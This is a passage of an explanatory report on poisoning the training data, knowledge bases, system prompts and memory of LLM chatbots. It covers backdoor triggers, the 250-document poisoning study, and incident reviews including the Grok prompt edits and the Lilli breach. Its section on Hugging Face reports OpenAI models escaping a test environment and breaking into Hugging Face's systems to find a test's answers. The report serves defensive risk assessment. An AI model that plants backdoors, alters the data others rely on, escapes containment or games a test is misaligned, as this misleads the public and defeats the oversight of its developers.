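# Data poisoning of AI systems through compromised organisational data, and its effect on public opinion

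## What data poisoning is and where an organisation's AI gets its content

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data that an AI system learns from or consults, to change its outputs. This report covers chatbots and assistants that run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own. Many organisations now offer such a chatbot to the public and connect it to their own documents. Anyone who can change those documents, or the data behind the model, can change the answers. The people who read the answers may never see the altered material.

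Specialists disagree about what "data poisoning" covers. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, limits the term to the training stage, when an adversary inserts or modifies the examples a model learns from. If an attacker tampers with documents that a finished model looks up, NIST calls this "indirect prompt injection", an attack through outside material that the model takes in while answering. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, includes "upstream knowledge repositories" in its summary, although its formal definition also covers only training. The wider sense suits an organisation judging its own exposure, since an intruder in its file store can reach both training data and the documents a model looks up. The two kinds of attack also overlap in practice. As NIST points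 out, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so an altered document can carry a false statement or a command that the model then follows.

Data theft requires only the ability to read stored data. If someone copies a hospital's records, its chatbot will give the same answers as before. Poisoning requires write access, the ability to change stored data, and the attacker may not take any.

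Language models state falsehoods fluently even when nobody has tampered with their data, and a single wrong answer looks the same whether it comes from poisoning or ordinary model error. Telling the two apart usually requires provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and who has changed it.

A user can also try to trick a model in conversation, for instance by persuading it to ignore its restrictions, which NIST calls a direct prompting attack. This normally leaves the stored data unchanged, so the next person to ask gets the usual answer. The exception is a system that learns from its conversations or saves notes from them. Hershkovitz recounts the standard example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose users rapidly changed its behaviour in 2016 by talking to it.

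Misinformation is false content, whatever the intentions of the person passing it on, and disinformation is false content that someone knowingly spreads. Poisoning can turn disinformation into misinformation. For example, an intruder who plants a false warning about a vaccine is spreading disinformation, but the agency whose chatbot repeats it and the parent who forwards the answer to a friend are passing on misinformation in good faith.

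### From spam filters to language models

Spam filters of the early 2000s learned from a user's own mail which words indicated spam, so anyone who could send mail could influence the training data. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, added common English words to the spam in a public collection of 2,893 messages and trained a filter on the result. The filter still caught the spam but marked more legitimate mail as spam. The share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, and from 94.5% to 84.5% in a version that discarded uninformative words. They saw no immediate danger, because the big spammers would have had to cooperate and filters with a long history of clean mail would change slowly. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, distinguished getting a message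 past a filter from corrupting what the filter learns, and judged poisoning real "but either impractical or defeatable". In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made a popular filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages, though at 2% the planted messages held over six times as much text as the original mail. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to that filter's mailing list, had still not seen spammers use such attacks. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that writes signatures for computer worms, which overlooks the 2004 report. Researchers later turned to image classifiers and then to language models, where *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough at every model size tested.

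### One question to a health agency's chatbot

Suppose a woman asks the chatbot on a public health agency's website, "Should I have the flu jab this winter?" She doesn't mention being pregnant, but the chatbot replies that the agency recommends the vaccine at every stage of pregnancy and that her pharmacy can give it to her.

That short reply draws on four sources. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, supply the language and a general knowledge of vaccines. The knowledge base, the agency's store of guidance pages, supplies this winter's recommendation. The agency also gives the model a system prompt, standing instructions that come before any user's message, to answer from official guidance and in plain words. The agent memory, notes that the assistant saves and consults in later sessions, contains a line from last month recording the pregnancy.

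The health agency is imaginary, but the design of its system is common. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) announced an assistant that answers the British public's questions from 80,000 pages of government guidance. The assistant runs on the same model as Anthropic's chatbot Claude, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), and reaches its models through Amazon's cloud, according to the technical manual *Support GOV.UK Chat*. The department responsible for the content therefore does not control the model's training, and nor does the health agency, which rents its model from a supplier.

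### What training puts into the weights

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights after each prediction to make the right token more likely next time. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights might need 11 trillion tokens. Developers collect much of this text from the web, where many strangers can publish, and no team can read it all.

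Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset, which adapts the model to a task or a way of answering. Developers typically show the model questions with ideal answers, then have people compare pairs of its replies and train it further to favour the kind they prefer. The health agency might fine-tune its rented model on a few thousand old enquiries and its nurses' replies. Hershkovitz considers these narrower datasets easier to influence than the pretraining text. They are also much more likely to be on the organisation's own servers, so an intruder at the agency might well find the nurses' replies but could not reach the supplier's pretraining data.

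Nobody can correct a fact in a model's weights the way they would edit a sentence in a document, because the weights don't store each fact in a separate place. *Accelerating Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) describes such knowledge as static until someone retrains or fine-tunes the model, at great expense. This is a serious drawback for an agency whose vaccine advice changes every autumn, and it is the main reason for having a knowledge base.

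### How the chatbot looks things up

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system looks up documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into short passages, and a second, smaller model called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words and gave each a vector of 768 numbers.

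When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system scores every passage by how well the two vectors match:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Here q is the question, p is the passage, E_Q and E_P are the two encoders, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding up the results. Suppose vectors had three numbers instead of 768, and the question about the flu jab was encoded as (2, 1, 0). A passage on influenza vaccination in pregnancy at (3, 1, 0) would score 2×3 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 7. A passage on kitchen hygiene at (0, 1, 4) would score 1. Some systems use the cosine instead, which divides the score by the lengths of both vectors so that only their direction counts.

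The encoders learn to do this from example questions, each paired with a passage that answers it. Training adjusts them until the right passage scores above the wrong ones. This allows texts to match without sharing words. In an example from Karpukhin and colleagues, their system can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage about the "villain" Sauron. On a set of real Google queries, their top 20 passages included one with the answer 78.4% of the time, against 59.1% for a standard keyword search. Commercial products often combine the two methods. OpenAI's *File search* documentation describes a tool that searches by keyword and by meaning, then ranks the results again before the model answers. Its default passages are 800 tokens long and overlap by 400, and a forum post, *Understanding Chunking and Duplicate File Handling in OpenAI's Vector Store*, gives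 a default limit of 20 passages per answer.

In the last step, the software places the best-scoring passages next to the question in the model's input, and the model writes its reply from both. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, trained with five or ten passages per question. Their version joined each passage to the question separately and then combined the model's predictions, giving more weight to passages with higher retrieval scores.

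An answer draws on only a handful of passages, however large the knowledge base is, so the health agency's thousands of other pages do nothing to correct a tampered page that ranks at the top. The similarity score measures closeness of meaning, not whether a passage is true or who wrote it. If someone alters one figure on the page about flu vaccination, the page is still about flu vaccination and will probably rank about where it did before.

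Lewis and colleagues showed how much a model's answers can depend on the documents it searches, although they were demonstrating a convenience, not an attack. They took 82 posts, such as the presidency of Peru, whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. They asked the same model, without retraining it, who held each post, first with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia to search and then with a 2018 copy. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy dropped to 12% and 4%. The model could still draw some answers from its weights. On another test, it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. The model was tiny by present standards, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how a current chatbot would perform, but the mechanism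 is the same.

### Who can change each place, and how fast

In the simplest designs, the system prompt and the agent memory do not involve the similarity search just described. The system prompt is ordinary text that the software puts before every conversation, so a one-line edit affects every user at once. Memory notes usually concern one person, and they are meant to outlast the session, unlike the running record of a chat. GOV.UK Chat uses such a record, made up of a person's earlier messages, as context, and *About GOV.UK Chat* tells users how to clear it.

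The table shows a possible arrangement for the fictional agency. The agency re-indexes its guidance every night by recomputing the vectors of pages that have changed. Other organisations will have different timings and job titles.

| Place | Who normally may change it | When a change shows in answers | How easily staff can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The supplier; the agency's technical staff, if they fine-tune | After the next training run and release, often weeks or months | Hard: return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) or retrain |
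| Knowledge base | Web editors, medical authors, and the staff who run the index | The next morning, after re-indexing | Easy for a known page: restore the old version and re-index |
| System prompt | A few developers | In the next conversation | Very easy, if they kept the old text |
| Agent memory | The assistant itself, the user, and database administrators | In that user's next session | Easy for one note, slow across thousands of users |

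An organisation can quickly correct the documents its AI retrieves, but an intruder with an editor's password can corrupt them just as quickly. Lewis and colleagues presented people's ability to read and write their document index directly as a strength, and *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) still lists direct writability among the main advantages of retrieval over knowledge held in a model's weights. Weights take longer to alter and much longer to clean. NIST describes two ways to remove the influence of particular training data. Retraining from scratch or from a checkpoint is thorough but costly, while adjusting the existing weights is cheaper but offers weaker guarantees.

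Someone also has to notice an error before they can remove it. A false sentence in a guidance page takes a minute to delete, but it can stay there for a year if nobody spots it.

### A hidden trigger or a general slant

Much of the older research studied attacks that made a model worse at everything, for instance by mislabelling its training examples. Such attacks are of little use to someone who wants to sway opinion, because people stop using a chatbot that plainly fails.

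A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists triggers ranging from single words to whole styles of writing. Without the trigger, the model performs normally, so it passes routine tests, and an organisation could fine-tune and deploy it without noticing the backdoor.

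The other aim is a general shift in what the model outputs on some subject, with no trigger needed. For example, the health agency's chatbot might overstate the risks of the flu vaccine to everyone who asks about it, while its advice on everything else stays sound. Poisoned content in any of the four places can cause such a shift, and training on that content can make it last. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites experiments in which control of 0.1% of the pretraining data produced effects, including distorted facts, that persisted through later training.

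The boundary between a backdoor and a general slant is not perfectly sharp. One of NIST's examples of targeted poisoning is a model that summarises text wrongly whenever a query contains a certain word, and if that word is common, the result looks much like a slant. The distinction is still useful to a defender. A backdoor can escape any test that lacks the trigger, but most people will never use the trigger either. A general slant reaches everyone who asks about the subject, which makes it the more direct threat to public opinion, but testers can detect it if they ask the right question and know what the answer should be.

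## Finding out what an intruder could change

An assessor's first job is to list every data store that shapes the AI system's answers and work out who can write to each one, including suppliers, the organisation's own staff and outsiders who might break in. Past incidents can help show what to include, but many accounts of them don't distinguish between what an intruder could have reached and what the intruder actually read or changed.

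### Listing the stores and everyone who can write to them

Each of the four places that supply the imaginary health agency's answers may consist of several stores. The knowledge base, for instance, exists as web pages, as passages cut from them and as vectors. The chatbot answers from the passages, so if someone changed a passage but not the original page, a medical editor who checked the website would find nothing wrong. The system prompt might be in a code file, in a database or on a settings page that a supplier runs.

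Conversation logs are easy to overlook. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reports that security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases belonging to the repair business Sears Home Services that had no password. They held 3.7 million transcripts of customers' chats with its AI systems and 1.4 million audio recordings. Companies keep such logs to check quality or to train models later. If an organisation fine-tunes a model on its old chats, the log is training data, and the assessor should ask who can edit it as well as who can read it.

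The assessor then lists every person and program that can change each store, since programs have accounts too. The health agency's nightly re-indexing program must be able to overwrite every passage in the knowledge base, so anyone who controls that program can do the same. Suppliers also belong on the list: the company that rents out the model, the cloud host, the contractor who maintains the website, and the firms that recruit people to write training examples. Wharton advises mapping data flows, prompt storage, logging and dependence on third parties for every AI system in use.

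Insiders are the hardest to judge. A web editor or developer needs write access to do their job, and a dishonest edit from their account looks much like an honest one. It is useful to check whether an insider can make a change alone or needs a colleague's approval first.

Even a complete list of permissions describes only who is supposed to have access. A software flaw or stolen password can give an outsider the same powers as a trusted employee, so the assessor also needs to know what outsiders have managed to reach at this organisation or similar ones.

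### Reachable, read and altered

Data is reachable if an intruder could have opened or changed it, read if the intruder did open or copy it, and altered if the intruder changed it. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (Kiledjian, 2026) similarly distinguishes what an intruder could in theory reach, what the intruder accessed, and what investigators have verified as stolen. Its last category is stolen data because theft is the usual worry after a break-in, but for data poisoning the category that matters is altered data.

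It takes different evidence to show that an intruder could reach data, that they read it, and that they altered it. A security test can show that data was reachable, and the tester should report whether the access allowed writing as well as reading. Access logs can show what someone read, provided the organisation kept them and the intruder could not edit them. Showing that data was altered requires comparing it with an earlier copy known to be good or checking a reliable record of changes, and an investigation into stolen personal data may not include either check.

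An incident can reach one grade without passing through the others. For instance, an employee who rewrites a system prompt may never have read anything without permission. A finding of "no evidence of tampering" is only as reliable as the search behind it, and companies seldom describe that search in public.

### McKinsey's Lilli: a claim of write access

Lilli is an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey launched in 2023 for its staff of more than 43,000. Like the health agency's chatbot, it uses RAG. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's technology chief, told The Stack that Lilli searches the firm's accumulated knowledge and cites the underlying documents in its answers.

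On February 28, 2026, the security startup CodeWall used an AI agent to attack this platform from outside, without a password. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent got in through an ordinary web-application weakness and within two hours could read and write the entire production database, which served real users. CodeWall reported that the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts, 95 configurations of prompts and models, and 3.68 million passages from the knowledge base.

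CodeWall claimed different levels of access to the items on that list. It said that its agent could write to the database holding Lilli's system prompts, and that an attacker "could have rewritten those prompts". It said that anyone could read the 3.68 million passages, which it listed among its finds beyond that database. By CodeWall's account, an intruder could therefore have changed Lilli's standing instructions, and with them the answers to tens of thousands of consultants. It is unclear whether the intruder could also have changed the research that Lilli looks up. CodeWall did not report altering anything, and nobody has reported altered answers.

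McKinsey fixed the weakness on March 2, the day after CodeWall reported it, and CodeWall published its account a week later. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said that the firm's investigation, with help from an outside forensics company, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised third party had accessed client data or clients' confidential information.

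Both accounts could be true, although they seem to conflict. CodeWall mostly described what its agent could reach, while McKinsey described what its investigators found had been accessed. McKinsey's denial also covers only client data. CodeWall wrote that its agent had retrieved a real employee's identifier and read individual employees' search histories, which McKinsey may not regard as client data. The most important question for poisoning is whether anyone changed the system prompts, but McKinsey did not mention them or say whether anyone had checked them for changes.

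Kiledjian found the weakness credible, partly because McKinsey had acknowledged and repaired it, but judged the claimed scope "not fully evidenced". CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof that would let an outsider check its figures. The 46.5 million messages might be records the agent retrieved, or only a count of rows. Kiledjian also doubted that the published details supported full read and write access within two hours. These are the opinions of an outside commentator who had no access to McKinsey's forensic findings. CodeWall sells automated security testing and ended its account with an invitation to potential customers.

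CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before the two sides agreed on a publication date. If so, McKinsey could have objected to the figures, which slightly strengthens CodeWall's version but falls well short of confirming the figures. Later coverage adds little independent evidence. The AI Incident Database classes the case as a real incident (*Incident 1412*) because CodeWall alleged access to a live system, and the only report attached to the entry is CodeWall's own post.

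Retellings have also changed the grades. Wharton wrote that McKinsey had found no evidence of access to client data "beyond the researcher's test", which implies that the researcher did see some. McKinsey's statement explicitly says it found no evidence of access by the researcher either. Wharton also reported 95 writable system prompts, but CodeWall's figure of 95 configurations includes model settings as well as prompts. An assessor who relied on Wharton's account would record client data as read and overstate the number of prompts at risk.

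Another dispute is whether anyone would have noticed a rewritten prompt. CodeWall asserted that such a change "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian called this too absolute, because it depends on whether the organisation logs changes to its database, keeps old versions of its prompts and watches for unusual behaviour. Any organisation can check its own system in an afternoon by having a developer make a harmless change to a test copy of the prompt and seeing whether a record of it appears.

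The question also affects how reassuring the absence of reported tampering is. According to Price, McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the weakness for more than two years. Someone else could have found it during that time. Kiledjian thought the nine days between discovery and publication were a short time in which to rule this out. McKinsey's investigators found no sign that another unauthorised party had accessed client data. To rule out earlier changes to Lilli's prompts, McKinsey would need to compare them with dated copies, and it has not said whether it did.

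Most commentators regarded the flaw as a conventional one. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, called it a classic application security failure that happened to reach an AI system. But many companies keep customer records and settings in the same database, and a company that adds a chatbot may put the chatbot's instructions there too. A weakness that would once have exposed the records can then also let an intruder change what the chatbot tells everyone.

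### Mercor: a break-in at a supplier of training data

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce training data for AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. This work gives Mercor and its recruits a legitimate way to influence models that Mercor does not own, and an intruder at Mercor might gain the same influence.

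In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys from the systems that installed it, including Mercor's. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) states that the intruder had access to some of its systems between March 24 and 30 and downloaded data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) states that the hackers published the malicious versions on March 27, which conflicts with Mercor's dates because it is three days after the intruder's access began. The same article reports that the hackers had first obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's access through a security scanner.

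A health agency that rents a model depends on the model's developer, which may buy data from Mercor. Mercor used LiteLLM, whose maintainer used the scanner. The agency has a contract only with the developer and cannot inspect the others, but it can ask the developer which outside firms contribute training data and how it checks what they deliver.

The scale of the theft is disputed. An extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. A class action filed on April 1 alleged that the breach had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. In a June 25 update after completing its investigation, Mercor (2026) said that "only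 a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, but did not give a number.

The AI companies worried more about their methods, because Mercor's files might have revealed how they choose and label their training data, which they keep secret from one another. According to The Next Web, Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects. Anthropic had not commented publicly by early April. In June, Mercor said the effect on customers' information was very limited, since many of them run the work on their own platforms. It also said that all the leading AI laboratories had increased their work with it in recent months. This is Mercor's own account, but the laboratories had strong reason to look closely before sending it more work.

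None of these accounts reports altered training data. Mercor described downloading and mentioned no changes to data in either its notice or its update. Nolan relayed unconfirmed reports that datasets belonging to some customers "may have been compromised", which could mean that someone copied the data or changed it. Copying would expose a customer's confidential information, whereas a customer whose data was changed may have to retrain a model.

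It is also unclear whether the intruder could have changed anything. Access keys often permit both reading and writing, and Mercor has not published what the stolen keys allowed. Many customers work on their own platforms, which offers some protection because access to Mercor's systems would not automatically have given the intruder access to theirs. The available evidence confirms that the intruder read data at the supplier, but there are no reports of data being altered.

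### Hugging Face and Anthropic: intruders who came to read

Many developers download models and datasets from Hugging Face, which hosts them for the public, so tampering there could spread to many other organisations. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents broke into part of its production systems in July 2026 and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

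Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion after escaping from a test environment (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on July 27. According to the summary in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the intrusion lasted from July 9 to 13, and the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write the timeline, said that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. On July 30, Quartz (2026) was still reporting the finding of no tampering.

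In its original disclosure, Hugging Face described its published software packages as "verified clean", but wrote only that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets. The second statement is weaker because Hugging Face did not say that anyone had compared the models and datasets with trusted copies. It also doesn't cover internal datasets, to which the agents had gained access. An organisation that had downloaded a public model that week would have good but incomplete reasons to trust it.

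In October 2026 another security startup, Cathedral, used AI agents to enter business systems at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that the agents got in through third-party software for sales and administration in less than 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages. According to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which included some customers' contact details and basic account records, but said that nobody had reached users' conversations, source code or model weights.

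The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of failing to disclose all its activity. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum. Neither company reported altered data, and nothing in either account suggests that the agents could have changed Claude's answers. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who called the risk of connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone.

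The systems that Cathedral reached could matter more at other organisations than they did at Anthropic. A company might let its staff assistant search internal messages and meeting transcripts, which makes them part of the assistant's knowledge base. Any outside application with permission to post or edit those messages can then change that knowledge base. An assessor who looked only at systems with "AI" in their name would miss this.

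### Grok: altered instructions that reached the public

In the clearest published case of a changed source altering a chatbot's public answers, no break-in was reported. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users in public on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone edited the system prompt of this version of Grok, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the edit "an unauthorized modification" in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

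Grok brought up the false claim that a "white genocide" is under way in South Africa when people had asked about something else. One user asked about a picture of a dog and received a long response about the killing of white farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Another asked about a baseball player. When users objected that this was off topic, Grok apologised and then returned to the claim.

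Grok was answering normally again later the same Wednesday, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the answers stopped within a few hours. Neither gives an exact time. Many of the replies were deleted, so it is hard to establish how many there were or how many people saw them.

Users noticed the problem because the answers were plainly out of place. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, documented the behaviour first, and journalists at Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed it. According to Platformer, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it published an explanation. A change that affected only questions about South Africa would have given users much less reason to be suspicious, since most would not have known how Grok had answered such questions before.

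In its statement, xAI said that the editor had bypassed its process for reviewing changes to the prompt. According to IT-Online, the company announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees cannot change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. xAI did not name the editor, but its new checks are aimed at its own employees and it reported no outside intrusion, so an insider is by far the most likely explanation. As heise pointed out, xAI also did not explain how an unauthorised person got such extensive access, or why nobody at the company noticed at first.

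A similar incident had occurred in February 2025, when Grok briefly ignored sources that described Musk and President Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made an unapproved change to the prompt. The February edit was less noticeable than the one in May because it affected only answers to a question that people had asked, and it left Grok's other replies on the subject looking normal. Three months later, one person could evidently still get a change past the company's review.

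Only xAI says that both edits were unauthorised, and no outside investigator has established whether this is true. The Decoder was sceptical because the changes fitted Musk's political views, and suggested that the company might be steering Grok deliberately. In either case, the edits are relevant to judging another organisation's exposure, because changing one short text altered the political answers that a chatbot gave to the public, with no retraining or new documents.

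Restoring the old text may not undo all the effects. After xAI removed the February instruction, The Decoder found that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained milder than before, although the company said that the prompt had not changed again. The site suspected that xAI was also using other controls, such as further fine-tuning, which publishing the system prompt would not reveal. On May 15, the day after the second edit, Grok's replies also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect, since the altered prompt reportedly included an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts in general, and xAI later blamed the same edit. Much of what outsiders know about that prompt comes from Grok's own replies, which are weak evidence because a chatbot can invent a description of its instructions.

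### The incidents by grade

Only the two Grok cases are graded as alteration. That is an unreliable guide to how often tampering happens, because the intruders in the other cases had different aims. CodeWall and Cathedral wanted to show that they could get in, the agents at Hugging Face were looking for test answers, and the gang that claimed the Mercor data put it up for auction. None of them had much to gain from changing what a chatbot tells people, so their cases provide little evidence of how a propagandist would use the same access. Quiet alterations are also the least likely to be discovered. The table records only what companies and researchers have reported, so tampering may have occurred in cases where it lists none.

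| Incident | Reachable | Read | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt, by an employee | No unauthorised reading reported | System prompt, according to xAI; some political answers changed |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt, probably by an employee who avoided review | No unauthorised reading reported | System prompt, according to xAI; public answers changed for several hours |
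| McKinsey's Lilli, February to March 2026 | CodeWall claimed write access to system prompts and read access to 3.68 million passages; McKinsey confirmed a weakness but not its extent | CodeWall reported employees' search histories; McKinsey found no evidence of access to client data | None reported; McKinsey has not said whether it checked the prompts |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Some internal systems for up to a week; write access to training data unknown | Personal data downloaded; customers' training methods possibly exposed | None reported |
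| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Part of the production systems | Some internal datasets and credentials | No evidence found in public models or datasets; internal datasets not covered by that finding |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Some sales, personnel and IT systems; no reported route to Claude's answers | Meeting transcripts, salary details, internal messages and some customer contacts | None reported |

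## Judging the effect of altered training data

Nobody has reported altered training data in any of the incidents above, so the evidence on its effects comes from experiments in which researchers poison their own models. The findings seem to conflict, because a few hundred documents were enough to corrupt a model in some experiments, while in others the researchers had to falsify most of the training text about a subject. Much of the difference is due to how training works.

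### How false text changes the weights

After each prediction, the training program calculates a penalty, called the loss, from the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p(next token | preceding text)

The loss is 0.11 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave it a probability of 0.1. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The formula does not depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence changes the weights in the same way as a true one.

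True and false text on the same question pull against each other. Suppose the words "During pregnancy, the flu vaccine is" occur 10,000 times in the training data, followed by "safe" 9,750 times and by "unsafe" 250 times. If q is the probability that the model gives to "unsafe", and the rest goes to "safe", the average loss is

−0.975 log(1 − q) − 0.025 log q

The training loss is lowest when q, the model's probability of writing the wrong word, equals the share of false sentences, 0.025. The 250 falsehoods would therefore give the model a 2.5% chance of writing the wrong word, but a chatbot that always chose the most probable word would never write it.

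If the same 250 false sentences all contain an odd phrase that appears nowhere else, then every training text with that phrase is false. The model can lower its loss by learning an exception for inputs with the phrase, without changing its other answers. A million more ordinary documents would make little difference, because none of them contains the phrase. This is why a rare trigger is easier to teach than a false answer to a well-documented question.

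Real training is more complicated, because models also learn from paraphrases and related facts, and one pass through the data may not minimise the loss. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that when training documents conflict, which claim a model learns depends partly on how often each claim appears and partly on how trustworthy its source looks.

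Poisoning with a rare trigger also does little visible damage. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated this exactly for a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. In their model, an attacker shifts a fraction π of one class by a distance α, the strength of the trigger, and gives those points the wrong label. The change in accuracy on normal inputs shrinks with π², so it is almost zero when π is small. If the neuron can only draw a straight boundary between the classes, the trigger strength needed is proportional to π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned points needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can learn a feature of its own, as modern networks do, the exponent is −1/4 and the trigger only has to be about three times as strong.

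Networks trained on three standard collections of images showed the same advantage for feature learning. But a single neuron is much simpler than a chatbot, and the formula does not fully account for the behaviour of language models. It implies that if the clean data grew twentyfold and the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, the trigger would have to be about twice as strong. In the largest experiment on language models, the trigger did not need to be stronger.

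### 250 documents for a hidden trigger

That experiment comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens per weight. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in each training set. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all.

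The poisoned documents were meant to make the models write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the phrase on 300 test passages. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of 50 means noticeably garbled text. The models wrote normally without the phrase. With 250 poisoned documents, the phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

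The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest training set was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model, a share more than 20 times as large. Yet according to the charts that Anthropic published with its account of the work, 250 documents had their weakest effect on that model. These results suggest that, at least for this kind of attack, success depends on the number of documents and hardly on their percentage. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

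However, a chatbot that wrote gibberish would annoy its users without changing their opinions, and writing gibberish is much simpler than making a convincing false argument. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as getting round safety rules, which earlier studies had found harder to plant. Thirteen billion weights is also small for a commercial model.

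Souly and colleagues tested a second backdoor, which made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the backdoor worked. When the researchers continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor gradually weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean data.

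Anthropic argued that the finding is of limited use to attackers because their main difficulty has always been getting particular text into a training set at all. Outsiders can try to do this through public web pages, including comments. An intruder with write access to an organisation's fine-tuning data has already overcome that difficulty.

### Fine-tuning: dilution offers little protection

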